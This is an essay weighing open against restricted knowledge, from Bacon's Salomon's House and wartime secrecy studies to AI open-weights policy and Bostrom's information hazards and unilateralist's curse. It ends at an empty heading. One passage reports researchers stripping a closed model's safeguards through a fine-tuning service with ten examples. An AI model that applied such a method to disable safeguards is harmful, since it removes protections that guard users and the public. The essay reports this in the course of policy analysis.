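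Bacon gives no reason for any of these decisions. The Father mentions no test for deciding what to publish and does not explain how the fellows settle disagreements. He never says that the weapons are among the secrets, although most readers will assume they are. It is also unclear whether the oath covers the apprentices and the "great number of servants and attendants", any of whom could presumably give a secret away.

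### A college that serves everyone

An essay in the journal *The New Atlantis* mentions that some scholars regard Salomon's House as a model for the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660. Bacon's writings contain good evidence for reading him as a founder of open, cooperative science. The fellows of Salomon's House build on one another's results, and none is a lone genius. Bacon says in *Novum Organum* that his method makes people of different ability nearly equal. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), he complains that Europe's universities do not exchange enough information.

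Several of the House's customs also favour openness. Many of its inventions are already in use across the kingdom. For every valuable invention, the House puts up a statue of the inventor and pays a generous reward, which gives people a reason to come forward. It honours foreigners in the same way, including Columbus. Fellows face disgrace and fines if they make a natural effect look more marvellous than it is. Barth's conjurer could not work under such a rule, since his standing depends on a spellbinding performance. At the end of the interview, the Father allows the sailor to publish everything he has heard "for the good of other nations".

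This evidence mostly concerns the benefits of research. The people of Bensalem get inventions, forecasts and advice, but nothing in the story suggests that they can check the fellows' results or learn how the fellows reached them. A farmer may plant the House's improved fruit trees and follow its storm warning without learning more about either trees or storms.

### A college that decides for everyone

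The opposite reading starts from the oath. *If Scientists Were Angels*, Liebeskind's 2023 essay in the journal The New Atlantis, attributes this reading to scholars including Jerry Weinberger, Amy Boesky and Howard White, whose *Peace among the Willows* (1968) was the first book-length study of the story. They have taken the secrecy and the travel ban as signs either of totalitarian state control or of a new scientific elite that keeps citizens comfortable and makes the country easier to rule. Liebeskind asks whether the usual charge against Bacon rests on a misreading, but she also calls the House a "secretive society of natural philosophers".

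Of the two interpretations, rule by an elite fits the text better. The House can withhold what it likes from its own government, which a totalitarian state would hardly allow. It can also learn what every foreign country knows while remaining unknown to all of them. When the Father enters the city, the people stand in the street in better order than any army. He holds up his bare hand as if to bless them, and the narrator says he looked "as if he pitied men".

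Bacon's earlier *Valerius Terminus*, a manuscript he left unpublished, suggests that he took the secrecy seriously. In it he defends the ancient custom of publishing some knowledge and reserving the rest for chosen successors, because the custom prevents abuse by those it excludes and strengthens the attachment of those it admits. Someone arguing for restrictions on dangerous research could use the first reason today. The second resembles Simmel's account of how secrets bind a group together, and it would apply equally well if the secrets were harmless.

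The essay in The New Atlantis defends the Fathers on religious grounds. It treats Bacon's Christianity as sincere and notes that he believed in Original Sin, the doctrine that human beings have been inclined to selfishness since Adam and Eve disobeyed God. On this reading, only the members of Salomon's House have enough spiritual discipline to use knowledge charitably, so they are right to keep some of it from people who might misunderstand or misuse it.

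The defence goes beyond the text. The Father never says the House fears misunderstanding or misuse. He does say the fellows pray daily for God to turn their work to "good and holy uses", which suggests they don't take their own goodness for granted. They also threaten one another with fines for exaggerating, which men who had overcome selfishness would not need to do.

Paterson, by contrast, argued in an earlier article that Bacon did not see Christianity as the ultimate guide of applied science. In *The Secular Control of Scientific Power*, Paterson (1989) asks what else might guide it. He examines Bacon's apparent suggestion that science would benefit humanity because scientists would share in political rule. But if scientists shared in government, it would be more urgent to know who could overrule them.

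### Who checks the Fathers

The story breaks off when the interview ends. In his preface, Rawley says that Bacon also meant to describe a system of laws, or the best form of a commonwealth, but put it off because it would take a long time and he preferred to work on his collection of facts about nature. Those laws might have said whether the state could demand a secret from the House, who appointed the fellows, and what happened to a fellow who broke his oath. They might also have left all this to the Fathers.

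The checks Bacon describes are all internal. The fellows consult one another, pray together and punish exaggeration. No outsider inspects their work, and nobody can appeal against a decision to withhold a discovery. A citizen could not complain about a withheld cure, because he would not know it existed.

The rules may not bind the Father himself. Solamona designed his laws to keep travellers from carrying home knowledge of the country, yet the Father lets the sailor publish an account of its most important institution and gives him and his companions about two thousand ducats. Bacon does not say whether the Father consulted anyone first. The Father may have had permission, or he may have expected Europeans to treat the account as one more dream. Bacon may also have just needed a way to explain how the story reached his readers.

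In 1621, when Bacon was Lord Chancellor, Parliament convicted him of taking money from people with cases before him, and he lost his office. He probably wrote *New Atlantis* a few years later. In the story, minor officials refuse the sailors' tips because they are salaried and will not be "twice paid". Despite his own experience of corruption in high office, Bacon describes no comparable safeguard for the men who decide what the whole country may know.

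### Jesse Norman on Bacon and AI

In 2026 the British Conservative politician Jesse Norman applied Bacon's ideas to AI in an essay for the *Financial Times*, which the blog post *Weekend reading links* (2026) quotes at length. Norman credits Bacon with a new view of nature as something to question and control, and with the insight that people can organise the production of knowledge. According to a summary by AI Directory, he thinks this ambition brought better food and longer lives, but also contributed to climate change and the loss of species. He calls AI "the industrialisation of Baconian induction" because it extracts patterns from huge amounts of data to predict and control. He worries that AI lets people do more without necessarily understanding more, and so risks separating power from judgement.

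Norman says the members of Salomon's House choose what to publish because they believe "that knowledge itself must be governed, not simply unleashed". He thinks AI laboratories face precisely the same dilemma when they decide whether to release a system. The comparison is apt for the decision itself, but the belief is Norman's inference, since the Father gives no reason for keeping secrets. The story also offers laboratories little help. It shows that someone must choose, but not how to choose well or how to remedy a bad choice.

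Maarten Buijs, in a trade-press column, also says that AI companies behave like Salomon's House, and asks whether they will eventually submit to the law, as Bacon did. The law that brought Bacon down came from outside his office, but his story includes no such authority over the Fathers in Bensalem.

Norman's claim that AI is the logical culmination of Bacon's method is harder to accept. Bacon considered it childish to generalise just by counting examples. He wanted investigators to compare cases where an effect appears with cases where it does not, and to rule out rival explanations until they found the cause. An AI system that predicts well from patterns may not have identified a cause, or may have identified one that its makers cannot state.

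Bacon's own argument gives more support to Norman's worry about understanding. *Novum Organum* argues that people gain power over nature by learning causes, so anyone who wants that power must learn them first. Someone who asks an AI model for a working program can get it without that learning.

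## The case for open knowledge

People who want knowledge to be open by default think that anyone who wants to stop publication should have to give a reason that others can examine. The Fathers of Bacon's Salomon's House, by contrast, can withhold a discovery without giving a reason.

Defenders of openness argue that other people can find a mistake in a result only if they can see the result and how its author reached it. If the result is right, strangers may use it for something the author never thought of. Restriction hinders both correction and new uses, and the loss is hard to see because nobody can point to the papers that strangers would have written. An official who releases something harmful may have to answer for it, while one who withholds something useful will probably never hear about it. Defenders of openness conclude that people who control knowledge will restrict too much unless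 they have to justify each restriction.

Few advocates of open knowledge want everything published. Most would let patients keep their medical records private and generals keep their battle plans secret. They disagree with their opponents mainly about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody is sure whether a result is dangerous.

### Alchemists and the Royal Society

European alchemists often wrote in a code that readers had to learn from somebody who already knew it. A recipe might call a metal a dragon or a king. Other scholars hid their results too. In 1610 Galileo announced what he had seen of Saturn as a string of scrambled letters, so that he could keep it secret and still prove later that he had seen it first. The astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to unscramble the letters and mistakenly got a sentence about two moons of Mars.

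The Royal Society gave people a better way to claim credit. In 1665 its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, started the *Philosophical Transactions*, a journal that printed dated letters and reports. An author could now tell everyone what he had found and still have proof that he was first. Readers could try an experiment and write in if it failed. In an essay of 1655, the chemist Robert Boyle, one of the Society's founders, had already urged people who knew useful remedies to share them.

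Boyle did not follow this advice in his own alchemy. In 1676 he reported in the *Philosophical Transactions* that he had a special mercury that grew hot when he mixed it with gold, but he withheld the recipe because he feared the harm it might do in the wrong hands. Isaac Newton wrote to Oldenburg to approve of Boyle's silence, and warned of immense damage to the world if the alchemical writers were right. They were wrong, so two of the century's leading scientists were guarding against a danger that did not exist.

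### Why patrons paid for disclosure

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known statement of the open ideal in a 1942 essay, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*. He described four norms that he thought scientists felt bound by. One was common ownership, which he called "communism". Under this norm, scientific findings belong to everybody because they come from cooperation, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Merton treated secrecy as the opposite of this norm. Common ownership also supports another of his norms, organised scepticism, because scientists cannot test a claim they are not allowed to see.

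Merton was describing what scientists believed they ought to do, but many of them also believe they ought to keep some findings secret. For a 1974 article, Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and they defended secrecy as a sensible way to protect a discovery until they were ready to publish it.

In *The Historical Origins of "Open Science"* (2008), the economic historian Paul David asked why people with money came to support open science. He begins with the princes and nobles of late Renaissance Europe, who employed scholars partly for practical help and partly for show. A prince usually could not judge a mathematician's work himself, and his rivals would laugh at him if he hired a fraud. He therefore relied on a scholar's reputation among other scholars, which the scholar could earn only by showing them his work and answering their challenges. Several patrons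 often competed for the same scholars, which gave the scholars more bargaining power. Galileo named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici family in 1610 and had a post at their court in Florence within months.

David's explanation is persuasive, although it rests on historical cases and an economic model and cannot be tested by experiment. If it is right, open science grew up around knowledge that patrons did not mind their enemies having, which is awkward for defenders of openness. Patrons rewarded disclosure when they wanted knowledge for display, but they had good reason to keep maps and weapon designs secret, because these lost much of their value once a rival had them.

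### When the German journals stopped arriving

The best evidence on the harm done by closure comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event cuts one group of people off from knowledge and leaves a similar group alone. The First World War cut scientists off in this way. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on incoming issues to show that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days from publication to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that lasted until 1926 and, in its first years, kept Germans and Austrians out of most international conferences.

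Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had depended on research from the other side with scientists who had not. The war disrupted everyone's work, so a fall in output after 1914 would not by itself show that losing access to research had reduced it. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to the leading research in their field were to work from what became the enemy side, mostly Germany. For American biologists the figure was 6 per cent. Both groups were in the same country during the same war, so if lost access did damage, the biochemists' output should have fallen more.

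After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. The study covers 8,734 university scientists between 1905 and 1930, and the pattern holds across countries and fields. Scientists who had relied heavily on leading work from the enemy side lost almost all chance of writing a paper that earned a Nobel nomination. They also introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Losing access to the most cited 1 per cent of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 per cent.

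Scientists kept citing enemy research from before the war, which suggests that they missed the newer work because they did not know about it, rather than because they refused to cite their enemies. The results also hold when the analysis leaves out chemists, who did the most weapons work, or allows for differences in war deaths. It is less clear how much of the loss came from separation in particular. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have produced less, and under some definitions of leading research the gap between them and the scientists cut off by enemy lines is not statistically significant. The war and boycott also took away conferences, visits and letters, not only journals. The study therefore measures the effect of losing a whole scientific community, and restricting one dangerous paper would presumably do much less harm to research.

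### Eleven thousand secret patents

Deliberate government secrecy is closer to what people now propose for dangerous research. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. Those who disobeyed could lose the patent, and the penalties later included up to two years in prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the roughly 11,200 orders issued during the Second World War, about one for every 25 applications. They covered radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and ways of refining fuel.

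Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so one cannot simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. Gross uses the fact that the office cancelled most of the orders together in November 1945. An invention from 1940 might have spent five years in secret, and one from early 1945 only a few months. Let *s* be the share of secret patents that later patents cited, and *n* the share for other patents in the same technical class and filing year. He estimates

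(*s*₁₉₄₅ − *n*₁₉₄₅) − (*s*₁₉₄₀ − *n*₁₉₄₀),

which removes any advantage that secret patents had in both years. If officials became choosier as the war went on, the method would mistake their better choices for an effect of shorter secrecy, but he finds little sign that they did.

Among firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had been kept secret for longer. The gap was largest in the first few years after filing and then faded, so long secrecy seems to have prevented some follow-up inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas. Small firms that received many secrecy orders often stopped patenting in the affected field, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. They may have stopped inventing in that field, or they may only have stopped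 applying for patents.

Secrecy delayed products too. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that were new in wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents turned up, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues.

Firms with government research contracts showed no detectable loss of citations, and the loss among other firms disappears when all the firms are analyzed together. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with reliable suppliers, which may explain why secrecy harmed them less. If so, much of the harm came from excluding trustworthy people.

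The secrecy also seems to have worked. New words from the titles of secret patents became common in books and in other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. This is good evidence that the public did not have the technology before then, but weaker evidence about foreign governments, because their spies did not publish what they learned.

### Genes and mice

Around 2000 a private company, Celera, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera charged companies for its data and restricted what users could do with it. If Celera sequenced a gene first, its restrictions lasted only until the public project sequenced the same gene, up to two years later. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) compares these genes with genes that were public from the start. In the version published in 2013, the genes that Celera had restricted had 20 to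 30 per cent less later research and product development. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, perhaps because researchers had already built their projects around other genes.

Celera may have restricted genes that were less promising anyway, although Williams found similar results with several methods. A more basic limit is that she measured only what happened after the genes had been sequenced. If Celera's investors would not have paid for the work without the right to charge for it, having the data early may have required some restriction. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had on average no important effect on later research. A patent holder has to publish the invention, while Celera used contracts to control the data itself. The contrast fits the view that losing access matters more than somebody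 else's ownership, and it is a reason not to assume that all restrictions are equally harmful.

*Of Mice and Academics* (2009), by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, studies a restriction on using and sharing engineered mice. Du Pont held rights over two methods of genetically engineering mice. One produced the OncoMouse, which is prone to cancer, and the other let scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. Anyone could read the papers describing these mice, but a laboratory that wanted to use one had to accept Du Pont's terms. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that made access much easier for academics.

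The researchers compared how citations to papers about the affected mice and to papers about other engineered mice changed after the agreements. Follow-up research on the affected mice increased significantly. Much of the increase came from people and institutions that had not worked with these mice before, and they took the research in new directions. Citations are an imperfect count of experiments, and mouse geneticists may not resemble other researchers. But the finding supports the claim that the owner of an idea cannot foresee everything that others would do with it.

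These four studies count papers, citations, new words, products and diagnostic tests, but they don't measure harm from dangerous results. If a secrecy order stopped an enemy from copying a radar set, the figures would not include the lives saved. If an open paper helped a poisoner, it would be counted like any other paper. The studies are useful for estimating roughly how much research and innovation we lose through restriction, but not how much harm it prevents.

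### Howard's warning in 2023

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, applied the open ideal to AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He attacked a proposal to license the most advanced models. Many of the people behind the proposal had connections to OpenAI and Google.

He argues that nobody can build a general-purpose tool that cannot be misused, just as nobody can build a pen that cannot write a blackmail note. The only way to guarantee a model's safety is therefore to keep it from the public and offer a narrow service instead. But those who hold the full model can do far more than the service's customers can. If AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get the weights. Rich organisations will train their own models, which he suggested would cost about $100 million, and others will bribe or steal. The public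 will be left with the service, and he fears a concentration of power that could undo the gains of the Enlightenment.

Howard wants governments to regulate what people do with models. He favours holding people liable for harmful uses, requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing vulnerable equipment such as machines that print DNA.

He was right that restrictions in one country would not keep strong models out of public hands, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025. He also thought that people might train large models by linking their gaming computers, but DeepSeek is a company with its own specialised hardware. His claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because only use does harm, is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. If thieves can easily copy a model's weights, then a company that develops a dangerous model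 gives them something to steal, even if it never releases the model.

### Riskier than what?

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues made a more careful case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked people who warn about open models to show that a release adds marginal risk. In their six-step framework, the assessor identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

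Both people and models can write convincing fraudulent emails, and spam filters and browser warnings stop many of them either way. A test that shows only that a model will write such an email leaves out most of the steps in assessing the risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too weak to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. For fake sexual images of real people, however, they took seriously the evidence that open image models had made abuse easier.

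The framework is good, and most people on either side could use it. The verdict is weaker because it depends on models and studies that are now more than two years old. "Insufficient evidence" also doesn't mean low risk. It leads to release only if one assumes that whoever wants a restriction must supply the proof. A critic who thinks the developer must supply it can accept the whole framework and reach the opposite decision.

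### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft posted on its website. Park (2026), in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI*, counted about 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing. By 2 August there were 235 signatories and OpenAI had joined, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Google and Amazon are also on the August list, but Anthropic is not. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter and opposed a possible ban in his first post on X, Fortune (2026) reported.

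The signatories compare open weights to the open-source software that runs much of the internet. They say a hospital or small firm could adapt a strong model without paying to train one, keep its data on its own machines, and avoid depending on a single supplier. They expect competition to lower prices. They also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can be stolen or can fail in ways outsiders never see.

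The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they think prohibition is the wrong response and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They don't name any capability that would be too dangerous to release. Their standard is sensible for fraud or bad medical advice, where governments can watch what happens and correct it. But when a harm might kill a very large number of people, waiting until it has been demonstrated is too late.

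Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out computers or build products on models they did not have to train, so they have money at stake. That doesn't make them wrong, but the length of the list is weak evidence that open weights are safe, and signing committed nobody to release anything. Open weights are also less like open-source software than they seem. A programmer can read open-source code and repair a faulty line, but somebody who reads a model's weights sees only numbers.

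### Restriction that moves the risk

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a restriction can make people less safe. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that most countries cannot train a leading model. Only 39 countries host large public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. For everyone else, downloading weights is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign company does not control. If rich countries block those downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody monitors how the AI is used.

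He has evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. In an experiment he cites, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Keeping the weights private did not prevent that attack, although a company that does so can inspect the examples and close the customer's account.

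A restriction that some people evade can still reduce total risk. Suppose it stops a share *s* of risky use and makes the remaining use *k* times as risky, because that use now happens out of sight. Total risk changes from 1 to (1 − *s*)*k*, so the restriction increases total risk only if (1 − *s*)*k* is greater than 1. If it stops half of the risky use, the other half must become more than twice as risky for the total to rise. Gomes estimates neither number. His argument is strongest where the people deterred are mostly harmless and the dangerous ones carry on, which would put *s* close to zero, and weakest where an attacker needs a particular model and cannot get a substitute.

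He also wants conditions on the release of weights. He would build checks into the chips that run the models and set up an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. His case for openness depends on somebody building this large system of control.

### Knowledge that could be catastrophic

The main objection to the open position is that nearly all its evidence comes from cases where the knowledge was useful and not catastrophic, such as biochemistry papers and cancer-prone mice. The wartime patents come closest to dangerous knowledge, but Gross excluded those from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He had good statistical reasons, since officials kept these patents secret much longer than the others, but the best study of government secrecy therefore leaves out the secrets that people most wanted to keep.

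A record without disasters does not rule out a rare catastrophe. If 10,000 results become public without a single disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule. That rate would be trivial for a harm the size of a factory fire, but for one that could kill millions, the expected harm might outweigh the benefit of all the papers and products that openness brings. Publishing is worth it on average if the expected benefit *b* exceeds *pH*, the probability of disaster times its size. The natural experiments provide some evidence about *b* but almost none about *p* or *H*.

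Defenders reply that this reasoning would justify restricting almost anything. Nobody can prove that a new result has less than a 3 in 10,000 chance of leading to disaster, and Boyle and Newton could not have proved it about hot mercury. So they argue that a large imagined *H* is not enough, and that anyone who wants a restriction should be able to say who would use the knowledge, what they would do with it and why they could not do it already.

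Advocates of open knowledge also deny that restriction is the cautious choice, because people often need knowledge about a danger to stop it. In January 2020 the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen and his colleagues released the genome of the new coronavirus, which went on to kill millions. Vaccine developers started work from the genome within days. A rule against publishing the genomes of dangerous viruses would have delayed them.

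This reply works well against broad restrictions but much less well against narrow ones. It doesn't justify publishing a tested recipe for making a virus spread more easily when a few laboratories could study it in private. Many defenders of open knowledge accept such exceptions but worry that they will grow, and the wartime patent system supports that worry. Any one of four agencies could get an invention classified, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted an order early, and an official at the time admitted to a natural tendency to "play it safe".

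In August 1945 the Patent Office announced that all remaining secrecy orders would end in 90 days, except those an agency specifically asked to keep. By the end of the year fewer than 800 were left, most of them on nuclear energy.

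## The case for withholding dangerous knowledge

People who want some knowledge withheld usually agree that publishing an ordinary paper or program does more good than harm. They ask for exceptions where the harm would be enormous and irreversible, and they object to openness as a general rule because it gives nobody a way to make those exceptions in time. Relying on critics to correct mistakes after publication doesn't help with a method for making a virus more contagious, because nobody can take the method back once it is published.

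Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, lists exceptions to openness that almost everyone accepts. Courts keep some facts from juries, and doctors testing a drug do not tell patients whether they got the placebo. It is harder to state a rule for dangerous research. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found conflicting principles in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI. Under one principle, AI research should stay open to all, while under another it is prudent to restrict access when misuse endangers public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". Many advocates of withholding would find the second principle too weak, because it does not cover a 1 per cent chance of killing millions of people.

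### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom defines information hazards as risks of harm from spreading true information, and he sorts them partly by how the information travels. Three of his types matter most here.

- A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as the four digits that open a neighbour's bicycle lock.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea without the details. A child who hears that her brother got into the locked biscuit tin with a ruler can work out the rest.
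- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing at something already public. Anyone can see the gap in an orchard fence, but a notice asking people not to climb through it tells every passer-by where to try.

Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and public discussion that singles out viruses as promising weapons.

Authors can often deal with a data hazard by publishing the finding without the details. This does little about an idea hazard, because a capable rival who learns that something is possible already knows the effort is worthwhile. Attention hazards are especially awkward for people who work on safety, because a good list of a country's worst weaknesses is also useful to its enemies. Censorship can also draw attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret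 Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom catalogued information hazards but did not argue for secrecy in general. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He also warns that restrictions have historically served special interests. Where a hazard does need a response, he suggests that people can invest less in looking for certain kinds of information, so they don't have to guard it afterwards.

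### Keeping the choice open

A scientist who withholds a result can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone. Advocates of withholding therefore conclude that anyone who is unsure should wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and it can justify waiting even when publication looks slightly better on current evidence.

The option is worth having only if the scientist might learn something by waiting, or if other people can use the time to prepare. It also disappears if somebody else publishes first. Whittlestone and Ovadya list this as one of the points on which AI researchers disagree. Some think another group will soon release whatever the first one holds back, while others think even a short delay helps if defenders use it, as programmers do when they fix a flaw before anyone announces it.

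Waiting can also kill people. Suppose a new laboratory method would save 10,000 lives a year, but has a probability *p* of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The scientist could delay publication for a year to check whether the method is dangerous. If the check is certain to find any danger, waiting prevents 1,000,000 × *p* deaths on average and causes about 10,000, so it saves lives overall only if *p* is above 1 per cent. If the check has a one in four chance of finding the danger, *p* has to be above 4 per cent. These invented figures make delay look slightly better than it is, because they ignore the lives lost if the method proves dangerous and is kept secret permanently.

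The argument from irreversibility cannot settle the matter alone, because the deaths of the 10,000 people who die during the delay are irreversible too. The coronavirus genome, released in January 2020, is a clear case for speed, since the virus was already spreading. The argument for waiting is much stronger when a result has little immediate use, as some critics said of the experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets.

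### Ten groups and one mistake

One person can publish a dangerous result even if nearly everyone else who holds it decides to wait. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

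The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful step to happen too often when several people can each take it alone. Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* groups has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. The probability that all of them correctly hold back is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one publishes is

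1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If ten groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With fifty groups it is about 92 per cent, even though each group still has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the size of people's errors. Each agent's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error, and the agent publishes if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each agent has about a 16 per cent chance of publishing by mistake, and four agents have about a 50 per cent chance of producing at least one publication. Nobody in the model is selfish, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. The winner's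 curse in auctions is a similar problem, because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated what the item is worth.

The paper's best historical example is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking a few could do little harm, and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The nuclear examples are less clear. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised what a chain reaction might lead to and was afraid, so at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Britain needed to know in case Germany was building a bomb. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the weapons. The paper leaves open whether either decision was wrong.

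Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should be less willing to act alone. They can do this by requiring stronger evidence. If the true values of possible projects also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of four agents should act only when her estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. People can also defer to a vote while keeping their own opinion. In the example with ten groups, the chance that a majority wrongly favours publication is about 3 in a million.

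A vote is hard to arrange when the information is the danger. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that outsiders cannot judge a secret result unless somebody tells them what it is, and whether to tell them may be the question in dispute. If only the people who already know the result vote, they exclude almost everyone the decision will affect.

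### Vetoes and shared mistakes

The same arithmetic is a reason not to let any one party block publication. Suppose a result is safe and useful, but any of ten reviewers can block it. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 40 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the point to censorship, where a reviewer who can reject an essay alone acts as unilaterally as an author who can publish it alone.

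Advocates of withholding can reply that a wrongful veto does less damage than a wrongful release, because somebody can overturn it later. This is often true, but it depends on the institution. In the American wartime patent system, one cautious agency could both impose secrecy and prevent it from being lifted early. A majority vote would protect against both wrongful vetoes and wrongful releases, although a group might reasonably require more than a majority before publishing something that could kill millions.

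These figures assume that groups make mistakes independently, but often they do not. They may read the same papers, hire the same advisers or use the same safety test. In the extreme case, where ten groups always make the same mistake together, the chance that at least one publishes falls from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. But the chance that a majority votes wrongly rises from about 3 in a million to 5 per cent, so a vote offers no more protection than a single group's judgement. Shared optimism is worse, because it raises every group's chance of error at once. Competition can also link groups' decisions, if one company's release makes its rivals feel they have to follow. AI companies face similar commercial pressures and use many of the same tests, so for them the 40 per cent is better read as an illustration of how risk grows with the number of groups than as an estimate.

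*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, objects that people who acted against the majority have often done great good, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although his colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scientists today feel less pressure to conform than scholars once did. Both suggestions are plausible, but the paper does not count good and bad unilateral acts. The case for conformity is best limited to steps that nobody can reverse and that could do far more harm than good, and few of the heroes in the post took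 such a step.

### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom later made a more alarming argument about technology as a whole. His vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need everyone's cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would do the damage. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*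 explains that devastation here means killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population, cutting global economic output by more than half for over a decade, or something equally bad.

Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* argues that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and an electric current, governments could hardly have kept the materials from everybody who wanted to destroy a city. The essay adds that forgetting the discovery would not have solved the problem, because researchers would make it again when they returned to nuclear physics.

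That weakens the hypothesis as an argument for withholding. If others will rediscover a black ball, keeping it secret only delays the danger, and the world has to use that time to build some other protection. Bostrom suggests much stronger preventive policing and global governance, which could involve watching nearly everyone.

The main objection is that such control is itself dangerous. A government able to stop every secret weapon could probably stop every opposition movement too, and its successors would inherit the same powers. If a worldwide surveillance system cut the yearly chance of devastation by 0.1 percentage points but added a 0.2-point chance of permanent tyranny, it would do more harm than good, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. Nobody knows the real figures. Bostrom himself had warned in *Information Hazards* that new ways to monitor and modify behaviour might lead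 to permanent totalitarianism, possibly worldwide. His hypothesis is conditional, and nobody can check whether there is an undiscovered technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. Still, the hypothesis gives a reason to look for narrower controls early, before a frightened public accepts broad ones.

### Weights as weapons material

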